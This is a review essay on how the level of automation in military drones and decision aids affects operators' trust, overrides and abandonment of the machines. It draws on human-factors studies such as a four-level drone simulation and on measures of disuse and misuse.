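# Does a higher level of automation make military operators more likely to abandon machine agents?

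## What do "level of automation", "trust" and "abandoning" a machine mean?

Armed forces are giving more of their work to machine agents, which are drones, robots, weapons and software aids that do part of a task a person would otherwise do. Some only gather information, while others sort it, recommend an action or act. The level of automation is how much of the task, and especially of its decision-making, the machine does without the human. Many military authors call this the "level of autonomy". Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have asked since the 1970s how operators respond as machines take over more of the job. A force gets nothing from a machine that its operators switch off, but a machine whose mistakes nobody catches may be worse than having none.

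It is hard to look up whether a higher level of automation makes operators more likely to abandon a machine. This is mostly because authors give "level", "trust" and "use" several different meanings, and the answer can change with the meaning.

### One drone at four levels

Suppose a drone flies along a desert road and photographs a vehicle, which its software can label friendly, neutral or hostile. The drone's operator watches video from it and three other drones, and keeps a map that will be used to route a supply convoy. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) describes a very similar simulation, run at four levels of automation, in which the drones looked for soldiers instead of vehicles.

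At the manual level, the drone photographs the vehicle and puts a notice in the operator's queue. The operator looks at the picture, picks a label from a menu and confirms it. At the advice level, the operator does the same, but opening the notice also brings up a suggestion that the vehicle is hostile. At the consent level, the menu is already set to "hostile" when the notice opens, and the operator either confirms the label or changes it. At the veto level, the drone enters "hostile" by itself and files the notice under solved cases. The operator can open the file and reverse the label but doesn't have to.

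The levels differ in what happens when the operator does nothing and in how much work it takes to disagree. An operator who looks away at any of the first three levels leaves the vehicle without a label. At the veto level, the same lapse leaves it marked as hostile on the map. Agreeing and disagreeing take the same effort under advice. Disagreeing takes more under consent, and agreeing takes none under veto. In this simulation, the levels also differed in tone as well as in authority. Under advice, a message might read "Maverick thinks this is a FRIENDLY" (Maverick being one of the drones), and under consent, "Maverick marked this target as an ENEMY". The difference is small, but operators are probably more likely to dispute a tentative message than a flat one.

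"Manual" is a relative word here, too. At the manual level the drones still flew themselves, avoided collisions, found targets and photographed them.

### Ten levels, four stages

Later authors most often borrow the list of levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater machines. The second column below follows Rebensky and colleagues' wording of the list, and the third applies it to the drone.

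| Level | What the machine does | The drone and the vehicle | Military phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator works out the label alone | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Lists friendly, neutral and hostile | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Leaves neutral and hostile | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one | Suggests "hostile" (advice) | In the loop |
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | Enters "hostile" once the operator confirms (consent) | In the loop |
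| 6 | Allows a limited time to veto, then acts | Enters "hostile" after a countdown unless the operator stops it (veto) | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Enters "hostile" and notifies the operator, who can reverse it (veto) | On the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Enters "hostile"; the operator finds out by checking | On or out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if its own rules call for it | Enters "hostile"; the operator may never hear of it | Out of the loop |
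| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Enters "hostile"; the operator has no say | Out of the loop |

The levels match the military phrases only roughly. A human is "in the loop" when nothing happens until that human acts, which covers levels 1 to 5. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a paper from the US Air Force's chief scientist, defines "on the loop" as the system running the whole function while the human can set goals and intervene as needed. In the same paper, full autonomy leaves the human no way to intervene, which is what "out of the loop" usually means. Level 8 falls between the two, since an operator who thinks to ask can still step in. Rebensky and colleagues counted it as out of the loop and excluded it and all higher levels from their experiment. People use terms even more loosely outside the laboratory. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*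 (Tan, 2026) starts from the complaint that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

"Veto" is also used for two different levels of automation. In the ten-level list, it refers to level 6, where the operator has a moment to stop the machine before it acts. The veto condition in the drone simulation was level 7, where the machine acts first and the operator may undo the result. The difference matters little for a label on a map, because the operator can restore the old entry with a click, but it matters greatly for a missile, because the operator can't undo a launch.

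A single number also cannot describe a machine that does several jobs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information (for the drone, finding and photographing the vehicle), analysing it (working out that the vehicle is hostile), choosing an action (deciding to mark this on the map, reroute the convoy or fire), and carrying it out.

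The drone's four settings differ in which stages they automate, as well as in how much. The first stage is highly automated in all four. Going from manual to advice automates the analysis, because the drone now assesses the vehicle. Going from consent to veto leaves the analysis unchanged and hands the choice and the action to the drone. An operator might welcome the drone's assessment but resent giving up the choice, or the reverse. Two experiments that both "raised the level of automation" can therefore have tested different changes.

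### Level, reliability and capability

The level of automation is how much the machine does without operator input. It is different from reliability, which is how often the machine is right, and from capability, which is the range of tasks and conditions the machine can handle.

A machine's level of automation does not indicate how much it can do. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter detects an impending crash into terrain, takes control at the last possible instant, flies the aircraft clear, and returns control to the pilot. *Autonomous Horizons* uses it as an example of full autonomy, although it performs only this one task. By contrast, a targeting aid that recognises hundreds of kinds of vehicle in all weathers may stay at level 4 for its whole service life because its commanders want a human to confirm every label.

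In practice the three tend to rise together, because it makes little sense to give more authority to a machine that cannot do the job. The US Air Force paper goes further and says that the level of autonomy increases as the system's capability increases. That is a fair description of how forces buy equipment, but an experiment that changes level and reliability together cannot isolate the effect of level, however many operators take part. Suppose a squadron replaces an advisory drone that labels 80 vehicles in 100 correctly with a veto drone that labels 95 correctly, and its operators then override the machine less often. They may be comfortable with the higher level, they may dislike it but accept it because the new drone is better, or they may not have noticed the level at all.

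Rebensky and colleagues dealt with this by keeping reliability at about 92 percent at every level. On each mission the drones missed two of 26 targets and, where they offered labels, got two of 24 wrong. Participants were told to expect about 90 percent reliability. But the drones offer no labels at the manual level, so the operator can see only the two misses. At the other levels the operator can also see two wrong labels, which doubles the number of visible mistakes even though reliability stays the same. This matters because people judge a machine by the mistakes they see. The comparison among advice, consent and veto is cleaner because the drones offer labels at all three levels.

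Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, paired people with a software agent that searched a grid for odd-looking circles and then reported 20, 50 or 100 percent of those it had found. They call that percentage the agent's capability, though most drone studies would call it reliability. They separately varied the agent's search path (orderly rows, random wandering, or straight to each target) but not its authority, so their results on trust are only indirect evidence about the level of automation.

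### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Most of this literature uses that definition. If nothing bad can happen when a drone is wrong, the operator has no need to trust it, so a volunteer at a desk who rates their trust may be describing something milder than what a convoy commander feels.

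Reliance is the behaviour of letting the machine do the work or accepting its output. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, which forms from beliefs and leads to intentions and then to behaviour. For example, an operator has seen the drone get most labels right (a belief), feels safe leaving the labelling to it (trust), decides to let its labels stand (an intention), and does so (reliance). Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. The operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it is more trouble than it is worth. A standing order to check every label would also prevent reliance, whatever the operator felt.

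Operators' trust in a machine does not always match their use of it. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016), a review by US Army and Navy researchers, cites operators who reported high trust but chose to work by hand, and others who reported low trust but relied on a poor machine because they were busy. The review concludes that a measured level of trust does not predict what an operator will do next. The same cases also fit Lee and See's weaker claim that trust guides reliance without completely determining it.

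Calibration is how closely trust matches what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's abilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Lee and See also define resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's abilities change. An operator who trusts a drone that is right 60 percent of the time about as much as one that is right 95 percent of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the machine. For example, an operator might trust the drone to find vehicles but not to identify whose they are.

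Most studies measure trust by asking participants about it. In the drone simulation, participants rated their trust after each mission on a ten-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". A widely used questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000 has people rate their agreement with a series of statements about a system. Dekarske and colleagues cut it down to three statements, including "I trust the autonomous searcher", so that they could ask after every trial. Such questions are easy to ask and compare, but they have known faults. Instructions can influence the answers. In a well-known early study by Lee and Moray, the experimenters told participants to judge a plant by its predictability and dependability, among other things, and Dekarske and colleagues suspect that this tied the ratings to the plant's performance. A single rating at the end of a mission also leaves out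 how trust changed during it. And a trust score of 7 out of 10 can't be compared directly with a machine being correct 92 percent of the time, so a questionnaire alone can show whether trust rises and falls with reliability, but not that an operator trusts a machine too much.

*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists other ways to measure trust, including behaviour, such as how often people agree with a machine, how much they delegate to it and how fast they decide, and bodily responses, such as skin conductance and brain activity. The behavioural measures need care, because if a researcher counts agreement as trust, the finding that trust goes with agreement is true by definition.

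### How operators abandon a machine, and how researchers count it

Abandoning a machine means giving up some or all reliance on it, from using it less than before to no longer using it at all. Abandonment takes several forms, which need different measurements.

The most visible form of abandonment is the mode switch, in which the operator turns the automation off or moves it to a lower level. Researchers count the switches or measure the share of time in manual control. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes Lee and Moray's simulated orange juice plant, where participants could switch each of three subsystems between manual and automatic control as they wished. This measure only works when the automation is adaptable, meaning that the operator can change its level while working. Participants in the drone simulation could not switch from the veto condition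 to the advice condition, so any who disliked the veto condition had to show it in some other way.

An operator overrides a machine by rejecting a particular output while leaving the machine on, for example by changing a drone's label for a vehicle from hostile to neutral. The usual measure is the share of outputs that the operator changes. It is the most direct of the measures but the easiest to misread when comparing levels of automation, because the effort an override takes depends on the level. At the advice level, the operator rejects a suggestion by picking another item from a menu that has to be opened anyway. At the veto level, the operator has to search through cases the machine has already solved. A lower override rate at the veto level might mean that operators trust the machine more, that they have more faith that someone else is checking, or that their queue is full.

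Manual rework means doing the machine's job again by hand. Participants in the drone simulation could take their own photographs at any time, and Rebensky and colleagues counted these as a sign of distrust. Some surely were, but the drones missed two targets on every mission, and an operator who photographed a missed target was supervising well. A higher level of automation also gives operators more time to take pictures, because they have less clicking to do. Drnec and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is acting on what the machine reports, from reliance in a narrow sense, which is taking the absence of a report to mean that all is well. Overrides show a lack of compliance, while extra photographs show a lack of this narrow reliance, and an operator can do a lot of one without doing the other.

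The last form of abandonment is refusal, where the operator declines to use the machine at all. In the field, this can mean leaving equipment in its case. Dzindolet and colleagues measured refusal in the laboratory. People judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present in some 200 slides of terrain, each shown for under a second, and saw a software aid's answer only after giving their own. They then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's, at fifty cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten random slides. Most chose their own. The choice had a small stake, and people made it once for the machine as a whole, which is closer to a unit's decision to adopt a drone than to an operator's decision about one vehicle.

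### When giving up on the machine is a mistake

None of these behaviours is wrong in itself. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its terms for cases where they are wrong. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, and misuse is relying on it too much. Their third term, abuse, describes designers and managers automating a job without thinking about the people left to do the rest of it, so the operator is not always at fault. Dzindolet and colleagues judge disuse and misuse by a standard of rational choice, under which a person should rely on an aid when that brings the best result and ignore it when it does not.

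Say the drone mislabels 8 vehicles in 100. An operator who would mislabel 15 without it, and who switches it off, adds seven mistakes, and that is disuse. An operator who would mislabel only 5 is right to switch it off, and handing the job to the drone would be misuse. The behaviour is the same in both cases. (This assumes that all mistakes cost the same and that the second operator has time to look at all 100 vehicles, which with four video feeds is doubtful.)

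Operators rarely face an all-or-nothing choice, though, and for decisions one at a time Dzindolet and colleagues use a finer measure. Their rate of disuse, $d$, is the probability that the operator ends up wrong when the aid was right. Their rate of misuse, $m$, is the probability that the operator ends up wrong when the aid was wrong. They estimated both from people's confidence as well as their answers, but the logic is clearest in plain counts. If the only choice is hostile or not hostile, an operator can be wrong when the machine is right only by overriding it, and wrong when the machine is wrong only by going along. With a machine of reliability $r$, the share of outputs that the operator overrides is then

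$$\text{override rate} = r\,d + (1-r)(1-m).$$

The formula shows why a raw count of overrides reveals little about supervision, because two operators can override equally often when one is a far better supervisor. Suppose 92 of a drone's 100 labels are correct and each operator overrides 10. The first rejects all 8 wrong labels and 2 correct ones, so $d$ is about 0.02 and $m$ is zero. The second rejects 10 labels at random, which removes about 9 correct labels and fewer than one wrong one, so $d$ is 0.10 and $m$ is 0.90.

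### The question in testable form

The question is whether operators abandon a machine more often when its level of automation rises but its reliability stays the same. To test this with the drone, we would compare operators who receive its advice and decide for themselves with operators who let it act unless they veto it. The drone would be right 92 percent of the time and make the same visible mistakes in both groups. We would then see whether the second group switches it off, overrides it, redoes its work or refuses it more often. Abandoning the drone should also take about the same effort in both groups. Otherwise, operators might abandon it less often at the higher level only because doing so is harder.

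If abandonment increases, its effect depends on which labels the operators override. If they override more correct labels, $d$ rises and the higher level has produced disuse. If they override more wrong ones, $m$ falls and they are supervising the machine better, although a commander who saw only the override count would think they had lost trust in it.

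## Why might more automation make operators give up on a machine, or rely on it more?

There are good theoretical reasons to expect either. Most build on the work of Muir, Moray and Lee, who developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s that operators hand a job to a machine when they trust it more than they trust their own skill. A higher level of automation can change both their trust in the machine and their trust in their own skill. It can also matter when operators aren't making that comparison, because at the higher levels the machine carries on unless someone stops it.

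### Trust against self-confidence

Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order as trust between people, which often begins with seeing that someone behaves predictably, grows into a sense that they are dependable, and ends in faith that they will cope with whatever happens. When Muir and Moray tested this on a simulated pasteurisation plant, they found something closer to the reverse, with faith mattering early on. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the experiment with undergraduates and did not find faith to be the best predictor of overall trust. The order in which trust develops remains unsettled, but the theory of reliance doesn't depend on it.

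That theory holds only if trust affects use. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tested this in four experiments on such a plant. Operators chose between automatic and manual control, and rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Faults affected trust gradually, over several trials. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust leaned towards manual control, while those with low self-confidence and high trust leaned towards automation. Trust and self-confidence, combined with each operator's standing bias for or against automation, accounted for 61 to 87 percent of the variation in use of the controllers.

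Those figures are very high for psychology, partly because of the method. Lee used a time-series model, which predicts each value partly from earlier ones. An operator who was running a pump by hand a minute ago is usually still doing so, a tendency Lee and See call inertia.

*Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) found that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances spoiled their manual control, very few switched to automatic, even when staying manual led to a catastrophic failure. Effort can't explain this, because engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command. This suggests that operators leave automation more readily than they return to it. But the literature review in *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) cites work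 on the same kind of plant in which participants did turn to the automation once they could no longer cope by hand.

### Later tests of the comparison

In one experiment in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), about 150 students dispatched delivery trucks while matching barcodes, and twice chose whether to switch on an alert that was right 13 times in 15. Those who never switched it on had far more confidence in themselves than trust in the alert, and the gap was smallest among those who switched it on both times. The result was less clear in another experiment, in which 50 people tried to spot a single hostile ship among 5 to 20 others. Trust minus self-confidence was only weakly related to their use of a software aid (a correlation of 0.27, just short of statistical significance), and some people with high trust and low self-confidence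 never turned the aid on.

In the ship task, people's accuracy without the aid had almost no correlation with how much they used it (0.007). If self-confidence leads people to abandon a machine, that confidence may have little to do with their actual skill.

Patton also averaged the published correlations between people's trust ratings and their dependence on automation, and got 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2 percent of the differences in use. This result can be reconciled with Lee's figures because the two measure different things. Lee followed the same operators over time and added their self-confidence and habits. The average correlation compares different people, and one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. Comparing an operator's trust with their self-confidence may therefore describe when that operator will switch, but be a poor way to identify which operators in a squadron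 will abandon their drones. A later review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence when automation became more reliable.

Other results are harder to reconcile with the theory that operators compare their trust in a machine with their confidence in themselves. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), 80 online participants judged whether an image was mostly blue or mostly orange, saw an aid's answer, and could then change their own. The aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent for half the participants and fell by the same steps for the rest. Participants became more willing to switch to the aid's answer as it improved and less willing as it got worse, even though neither their trust nor their self-confidence changed.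 The theory predicts that use will stay the same if both of these do. But participants may have switched more often to the better aid without forming any view of it. A perfect aid disagrees with people only when they are wrong, probably on the images they were least sure about, while an aid at 50 percent often contradicts people who are right and feel sure of it.

The evidence closest to military work comes from *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025). In the experiment, 17 US Army aviators handled four simulated cockpit tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation. Neither their trust ratings nor the automation's reliability, which was 70 percent in some trials and 90 percent in others, predicted how long they left it on. With so few aviators and trials of about five minutes, the experiment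 could easily have missed a modest effect.

Operators' self-confidence can also change as they work with the machine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, people who were more confident before they saw the AI's advice relied on it slightly less, while those who were more confident when working with it relied on it more. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, model trust and self-confidence as coupled. The simple comparison is still the usual starting point, and *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses it to frame its hypotheses about when people delegate to an AI system.

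### How a reasonable operator ends up switching off a better machine

In the earlier example, the drone labels 92 of every 100 vehicles correctly, and the operator alone would get 85 right. The operator roughly knows their own accuracy but has to estimate the drone's from its performance. Four of its first 20 labels are wrong, so the operator estimates its accuracy at 80 percent, lower than their own, and takes over. This leads to seven more errors per 100 vehicles than if the drone had kept labeling.

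An operator who judges a machine mainly by its recent performance can give up on it after a bad run, even without any prejudice against machines. Such runs are not very rare. A drone that gets 8 percent of its labels wrong has about a 7 percent chance of getting at least four of 20 wrong, so in a unit of 30 operators who each see 20 labels, about two would see this happen.

An operator who underrates the drone and switches it off also tends to stay mistaken, because they see no more of its labels and go on believing the figure is 80. If they had overrated it, they would have kept using it and gradually learned the true figure from its labels. Inertia makes underrating even harder to correct. If the operator won't change modes for an advantage of less than three points, their estimate of the drone has to reach 88 before they go back to it, and they see no new labels that could raise it.

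Lee and See note that operators can watch a machine that only gathers information even when they aren't relying on it, but they can watch a machine that carries out actions only if they let it act. They suggest this as one reason why trust doesn't fully recover after a machine improves. In the drone example, an operator at the advice level who ignores the suggestions still sees them and may notice that they are usually right, but an operator at the veto level who takes the job back gets no more evidence of how well the drone does it. So even if operators were equally likely to give up on the drone at both levels, they would probably take longer to return to it at the veto level.

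Operators can also misjudge their own accuracy. If the operator in this example believed they were 95 percent accurate, they would take over even if they estimated the drone's accuracy perfectly. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

### Reasons to abandon a machine that decides more

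Operators handle every label under advice, but under veto they are also responsible for labels they were never asked to check. Taking the job back is one way to regain control over work they are responsible for. *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) offers some indirect support for this idea. Participants ran a simulated plant and could delegate work either to automation or to what they believed was a human colleague. Trust was more closely tied to delegation when the partner was a machine. One explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with a colleague but carry it alone with a machine, so doubts about the machine have more effect on whether they delegate. But responsibility could also lead operators to rely on the drone more, if they come to see a wrong label it entered as the drone's mistake and not theirs.

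A machine that acts without the operator's approval also has fewer occasions to show what it is doing. Balfe and colleagues watched experienced British rail signallers working with software that sets routes for trains and decides which late train goes first. The software doesn't indicate which route it will set next. Signallers seldom turned it off, but they often stepped in to block or force a decision. Of the qualities they rated, understanding what the software was doing was the most strongly related to trust, ahead of reliability. (Railway software has to be very reliable, so reliability may not have varied enough to matter.) Laboratory work suggests the same. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant one, and people kept using automation with a fault they already knew about.

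Operators may also give up on a machine because they expected it to be perfect and found that it isn't. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described a related pattern, which they called "algorithm aversion". People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including mistakes, were less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it beat a human. They argued that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. This is a stronger claim than the comparison of trust with self-confidence. In the worked example, the operator's trust fell to 80 percent after four mistakes in 20, but an averse operator's trust might fall that far after one.

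A higher level of automation plausibly raises operators' expectations, though this link is less direct. A force that lets a drone label vehicles without asking seems to vouch for it, so an error may shock operators more than it would from a drone that only makes suggestions. But Lee and See report that trust holds up better when reliability starts high and declines than when it starts low and improves, which is evidence against this. An error may do less damage to trust if the machine has a good record, and more if operators were merely promised perfection.

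Finally, a machine's errors may do more harm when it is more automated. A wrong suggestion does no harm if the operator rejects it, but a wrong label that the drone has already entered may send a convoy the wrong way before anyone checks it. Suppose each of the drone's 8 errors does twice the damage of one of the operator's 15. The drone's errors then do as much damage as 16 of the operator's, so the operator is right to take over even though the drone is more accurate.

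Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, used a task whose scoring makes the trade-off explicit. People supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. They gained 3 points if they let it work and it succeeded, lost 4 if it failed, and scored nothing if they stepped in. With a probability of success $p$, leaving the robot alone pays when

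$$3p - 4(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 57\%.$$

If a failure lost 12 points instead of 4, the threshold would be 80 percent. Supervisors should then intervene more often, even though the robot is no worse and their trust in it hasn't fallen. In the experiment, most people were more likely to intervene when their trust was low, particularly when obstacles made the task harder. The researchers inferred trust partly from the interventions themselves, so their method produces some of that link, although their trust estimates did match the trust people reported.

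### Reasons to rely on it more

Operators who give up a machine that does more have to take back more work, and busy operators may not have time for it. Ranes and colleagues found that aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to turn on the automation when their workload was high. In Patton's ship task, people used the aid 52 percent of the time with five ships on the screen and 63 percent with twenty. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure also increased reliance on the AI's advice. But automation does not always make people feel less busy. The aviators performed better the longer they left the automation on, but they rated their workload no lower, perhaps because they kept watching the automation.

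Operators also lose skill and awareness when a machine does the job for them, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Loss of awareness keeps trust high, because operators don't notice the errors that would lower it. Lee and See review experiments in which people who only had to monitor a machine caught almost all its failures, while people who also had other tasks missed many of them when the machine was usually reliable. Experienced pilots did no better. In one flight simulation, people detected substantially more of the later failures after a monitoring task was handed back to them for ten minutes.

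Loss of skill can make operators less likely to take over, because it lowers the accuracy they compare with the machine's. If months of watching the drone reduce the operator's own accuracy from 85 to 75 percent, and the operator knows it, the same bad run of labels no longer leads to a takeover, because the drone's 80 percent is now better than the operator's 75. If the drone's accuracy really had dropped to 70 percent, a takeover would not be disuse, but the operator may be less able to step in when it matters. Practice by hand does not always make people more likely to abandon a machine, however. Patton's students chose the truck alert more often if they had first done the task without it, possibly because they could see what it added.

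The simplest reason for greater reliance is the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever happens if they do nothing. They may be inattentive, want to avoid the effort, or take the default as a recommendation. The default effect differs from inertia, the tendency to keep doing what one was already doing, which kept the operators of the simulated plant in manual control. Operators must act to accept the machine's choice under advice but not under veto, so switching from advice to veto can immediately raise measured reliance without changing anyone's opinion of the machine.

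### Why override rates at different levels don't compare

In a hypothetical example, the drone produces 100 labels, 8 of them wrong, and the operator has time to examine only 60. The operator catches 80 percent of the wrong labels among those 60 and mistakenly rejects 4 percent of the correct ones. The operator's attention and judgement are the same at both levels of automation.

| Per 100 labels | Advice | Veto |
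|---|---|---|
| Labels the operator examines | 60 | 60 |
| Labels the operator rejects | 6 | 6 |
| Override rate | 10% (6 of 60 answered) | 6% (6 of 100 entered) |
| Labels that count as accepted | 54 | 94 |
| Wrong drone labels on the map | 1 | 4 |
| Vehicles with no label | 40 | 0 |

The override rate falls by two fifths and acceptance rises from 54 to 94, and an analyst could easily conclude that operators trust the drone more when it has more authority. All that has changed is what happens to the 40 labels nobody looked at. In general, if the operator examines a share $a$ of the outputs, the override rate under veto is

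$$a\,[\,r\,d + (1-r)(1-m)\,],$$

which is the earlier formula multiplied by $a$, with $d$ and $m$ now covering only the outputs the operator examines. Lower attention reduces overrides of correct and incorrect labels alike. Across all 100 labels, disuse falls from 4 to about 2 percent, which looks like an improvement, while misuse rises from 20 to 52 percent.

Common definitions of reliance make the problem worse. In the report by Ranes and colleagues, a table of recommended measures describes reliance as making no attempt to override the automation, even when it makes mistakes. By that definition, an operator who falls asleep at the veto level is fully reliant. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests of AI use need both $d$ and $m$. A fair comparison between levels of automation needs both too, along with a record of which outputs the operator looked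 at.

### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms predict different patterns of reliance when a machine goes from giving advice to acting unless the operator vetoes it, with its reliability unchanged. Most also predict when the effect should shrink.

| Mechanism | Expected change at the higher level | When the effect should shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility without control | More switching off and refusal, even before any error | Someone else takes responsibility, or operators can choose the level |
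| Less insight | More interventions to block or force decisions, especially odd-looking ones | The machine shows its plans and reasons |
| Higher expectations | No difference until an error, then a sharper drop in use | Operators learn the error rate beforehand |
| Costlier errors | More checking and overriding where the stakes are high | Operators can undo errors cheaply |
| No view of the machine after takeover | Longer abandonment once it starts | The machine keeps showing what it would have done |
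| Workload | Less abandonment, above all at busy times | The operator has few other tasks |
| Fading skill and awareness | Reliance and missed errors that grow over weeks or months | Operators regularly work by hand |
| Default effect | An immediate fall in overrides of right and wrong outputs alike | Every output needs a click |

Several of these effects can operate at once, and together they may produce extremes rather than moderate reliance. Lee and See point out that trust and use reinforce each other. Operators who rely on a machine see it work and trust it more, while those who don't rely on it have no chance to learn how well it works. Small initial differences can therefore lead some operators to fully automatic control and others to fully manual control. Suppose nine of a squadron's ten operators never change the drone's labels, and the tenth has switched off the automatic labelling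 and labels everything by hand. The squadron does 10 percent of its labelling manually, the same as if all ten operators took back one label in ten. But in the first case, one operator has abandoned the machine and the other nine may no longer be checking it.

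## Do operators trust drones and robots less when the machines decide more?

Experiments with simulated drones and ground robots give little sign that operators trust a machine less when it decides more. Operators' behavior changes more than the trust they report, and they often check the machine less at the highest levels of automation. There are exceptions, and the experiments are small. The most useful experiment is still Rebensky and colleagues' drone simulation, because it kept the drones' accuracy the same at every level.

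### Four missions at four levels

The analysis covers 41 people with an average age of 24. More than half had no experience with drones, and most of the others had less than five hours. They studied training slides for about ten minutes, practised for three minutes at the manual level, and then flew four five-minute missions, one at each level, in varying order. At the end of each mission they used their map to choose a road free of enemies for the convoy.

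| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Rated effectiveness, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| People who chose an unsafe road | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants performed better, with less stress and effort, under consent and veto than under manual and advice. These measures did not differ significantly between manual and advice, or between consent and veto. So the benefit came when the drones started filling in the labels themselves, with no measurable gain from also giving them the final say. The numbers of unsafe roads are too small to rank the levels, since even the gap between four people and none would arise by chance about one time in eight.

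Trust ratings differed little between levels of automation. Differences at least this large would appear about one time in four even if the level had no effect (p = 0.262). The number of photographs that participants took by hand, which Rebensky and colleagues used to measure distrust, did differ between levels (p = 0.039). Participants took the most under advice and the next most under consent. If these photographs show distrust, people distrusted the drones most when the drones only made suggestions, and less when the drones decided everything.

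Participants left more of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected under veto than at any other level. They also found fewer of the targets that the drones had missed, fewer even than at the manual level. This is the kind of misuse that the default effect would produce.

Disuse is harder to detect because Rebensky and colleagues don't report how often participants changed a correct label. Under advice, participants caught more of the drones' mistakes than under veto, but correctly identified fewer targets overall. They must therefore have failed to identify some targets that the drones had labelled correctly. Either they rejected correct suggestions, which would be disuse, or they ran out of time before answering every notice.

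Some participants did resent the highest level of automation. "I did not like the drone making the choices for me," one wrote, and another liked veto least because it left them "just reviewing". These comments fit the idea that operators dislike being responsible for decisions they don't make. But this dislike did not lead to closer supervision. Participants could have gone back over the solved cases or taken more photographs, but on average they corrected fewer labels and took fewer photographs under veto than under advice.

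### What the extra photographs measured

When participants took photographs, they redid the drones' work of finding targets, which was equally automated at all four levels. Someone who objected to the drones' authority over labels would more naturally have changed the labels. So if the photographs do show distrust, it had spread from the drones' labeling to their search for targets.

Rebensky and colleagues suggest that spare time explains part of the pattern. In their account, participants were too busy to take many photographs under manual, had more time under advice and consent, and became complacent under veto. The workload scores only partly fit this account, because participants found advice almost exactly as demanding as manual but took the most photographs under advice.

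The tentative wording of the advice messages may also have mattered. Many participants said they second-guessed themselves after a wrong suggestion. They also described consent as more accurate, although the drones were equally accurate in both conditions.

A third possibility is that participants were reacting to the mistakes they saw. Under manual, there were no wrong labels to see. Under advice and consent, participants had to open every notice, so they could hardly avoid seeing the two wrong labels. Under veto, the same labels were among the solved cases, where participants would find them only by looking. Mistakes were therefore most visible at the two middle levels, where photographs were also most common. If this explanation is right, a higher level of automation reduces checking partly because operators see fewer of the errors that would prompt it. The experiment can't separate this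 from the effects of wording or spare time.

Whatever prompted the photographs, many were useful. Participants found more of the missed targets under advice and consent than under manual or veto.

The photographs could vary while the trust ratings stayed flat because the two measure different things. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, argue that questionnaires mostly capture how trustworthy people think a machine is, while behaviour also depends on how much risk they see. In their experiment, 28 people directed simulated search-and-rescue drones and could update a trust score at any moment. Behaviour that indicated high trust was more common when people's scores were high. The researchers varied the quality of the machine's flight-path advice, not its level of automation, so their result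 is relevant here only to how trust is measured.

### How firm these numbers are

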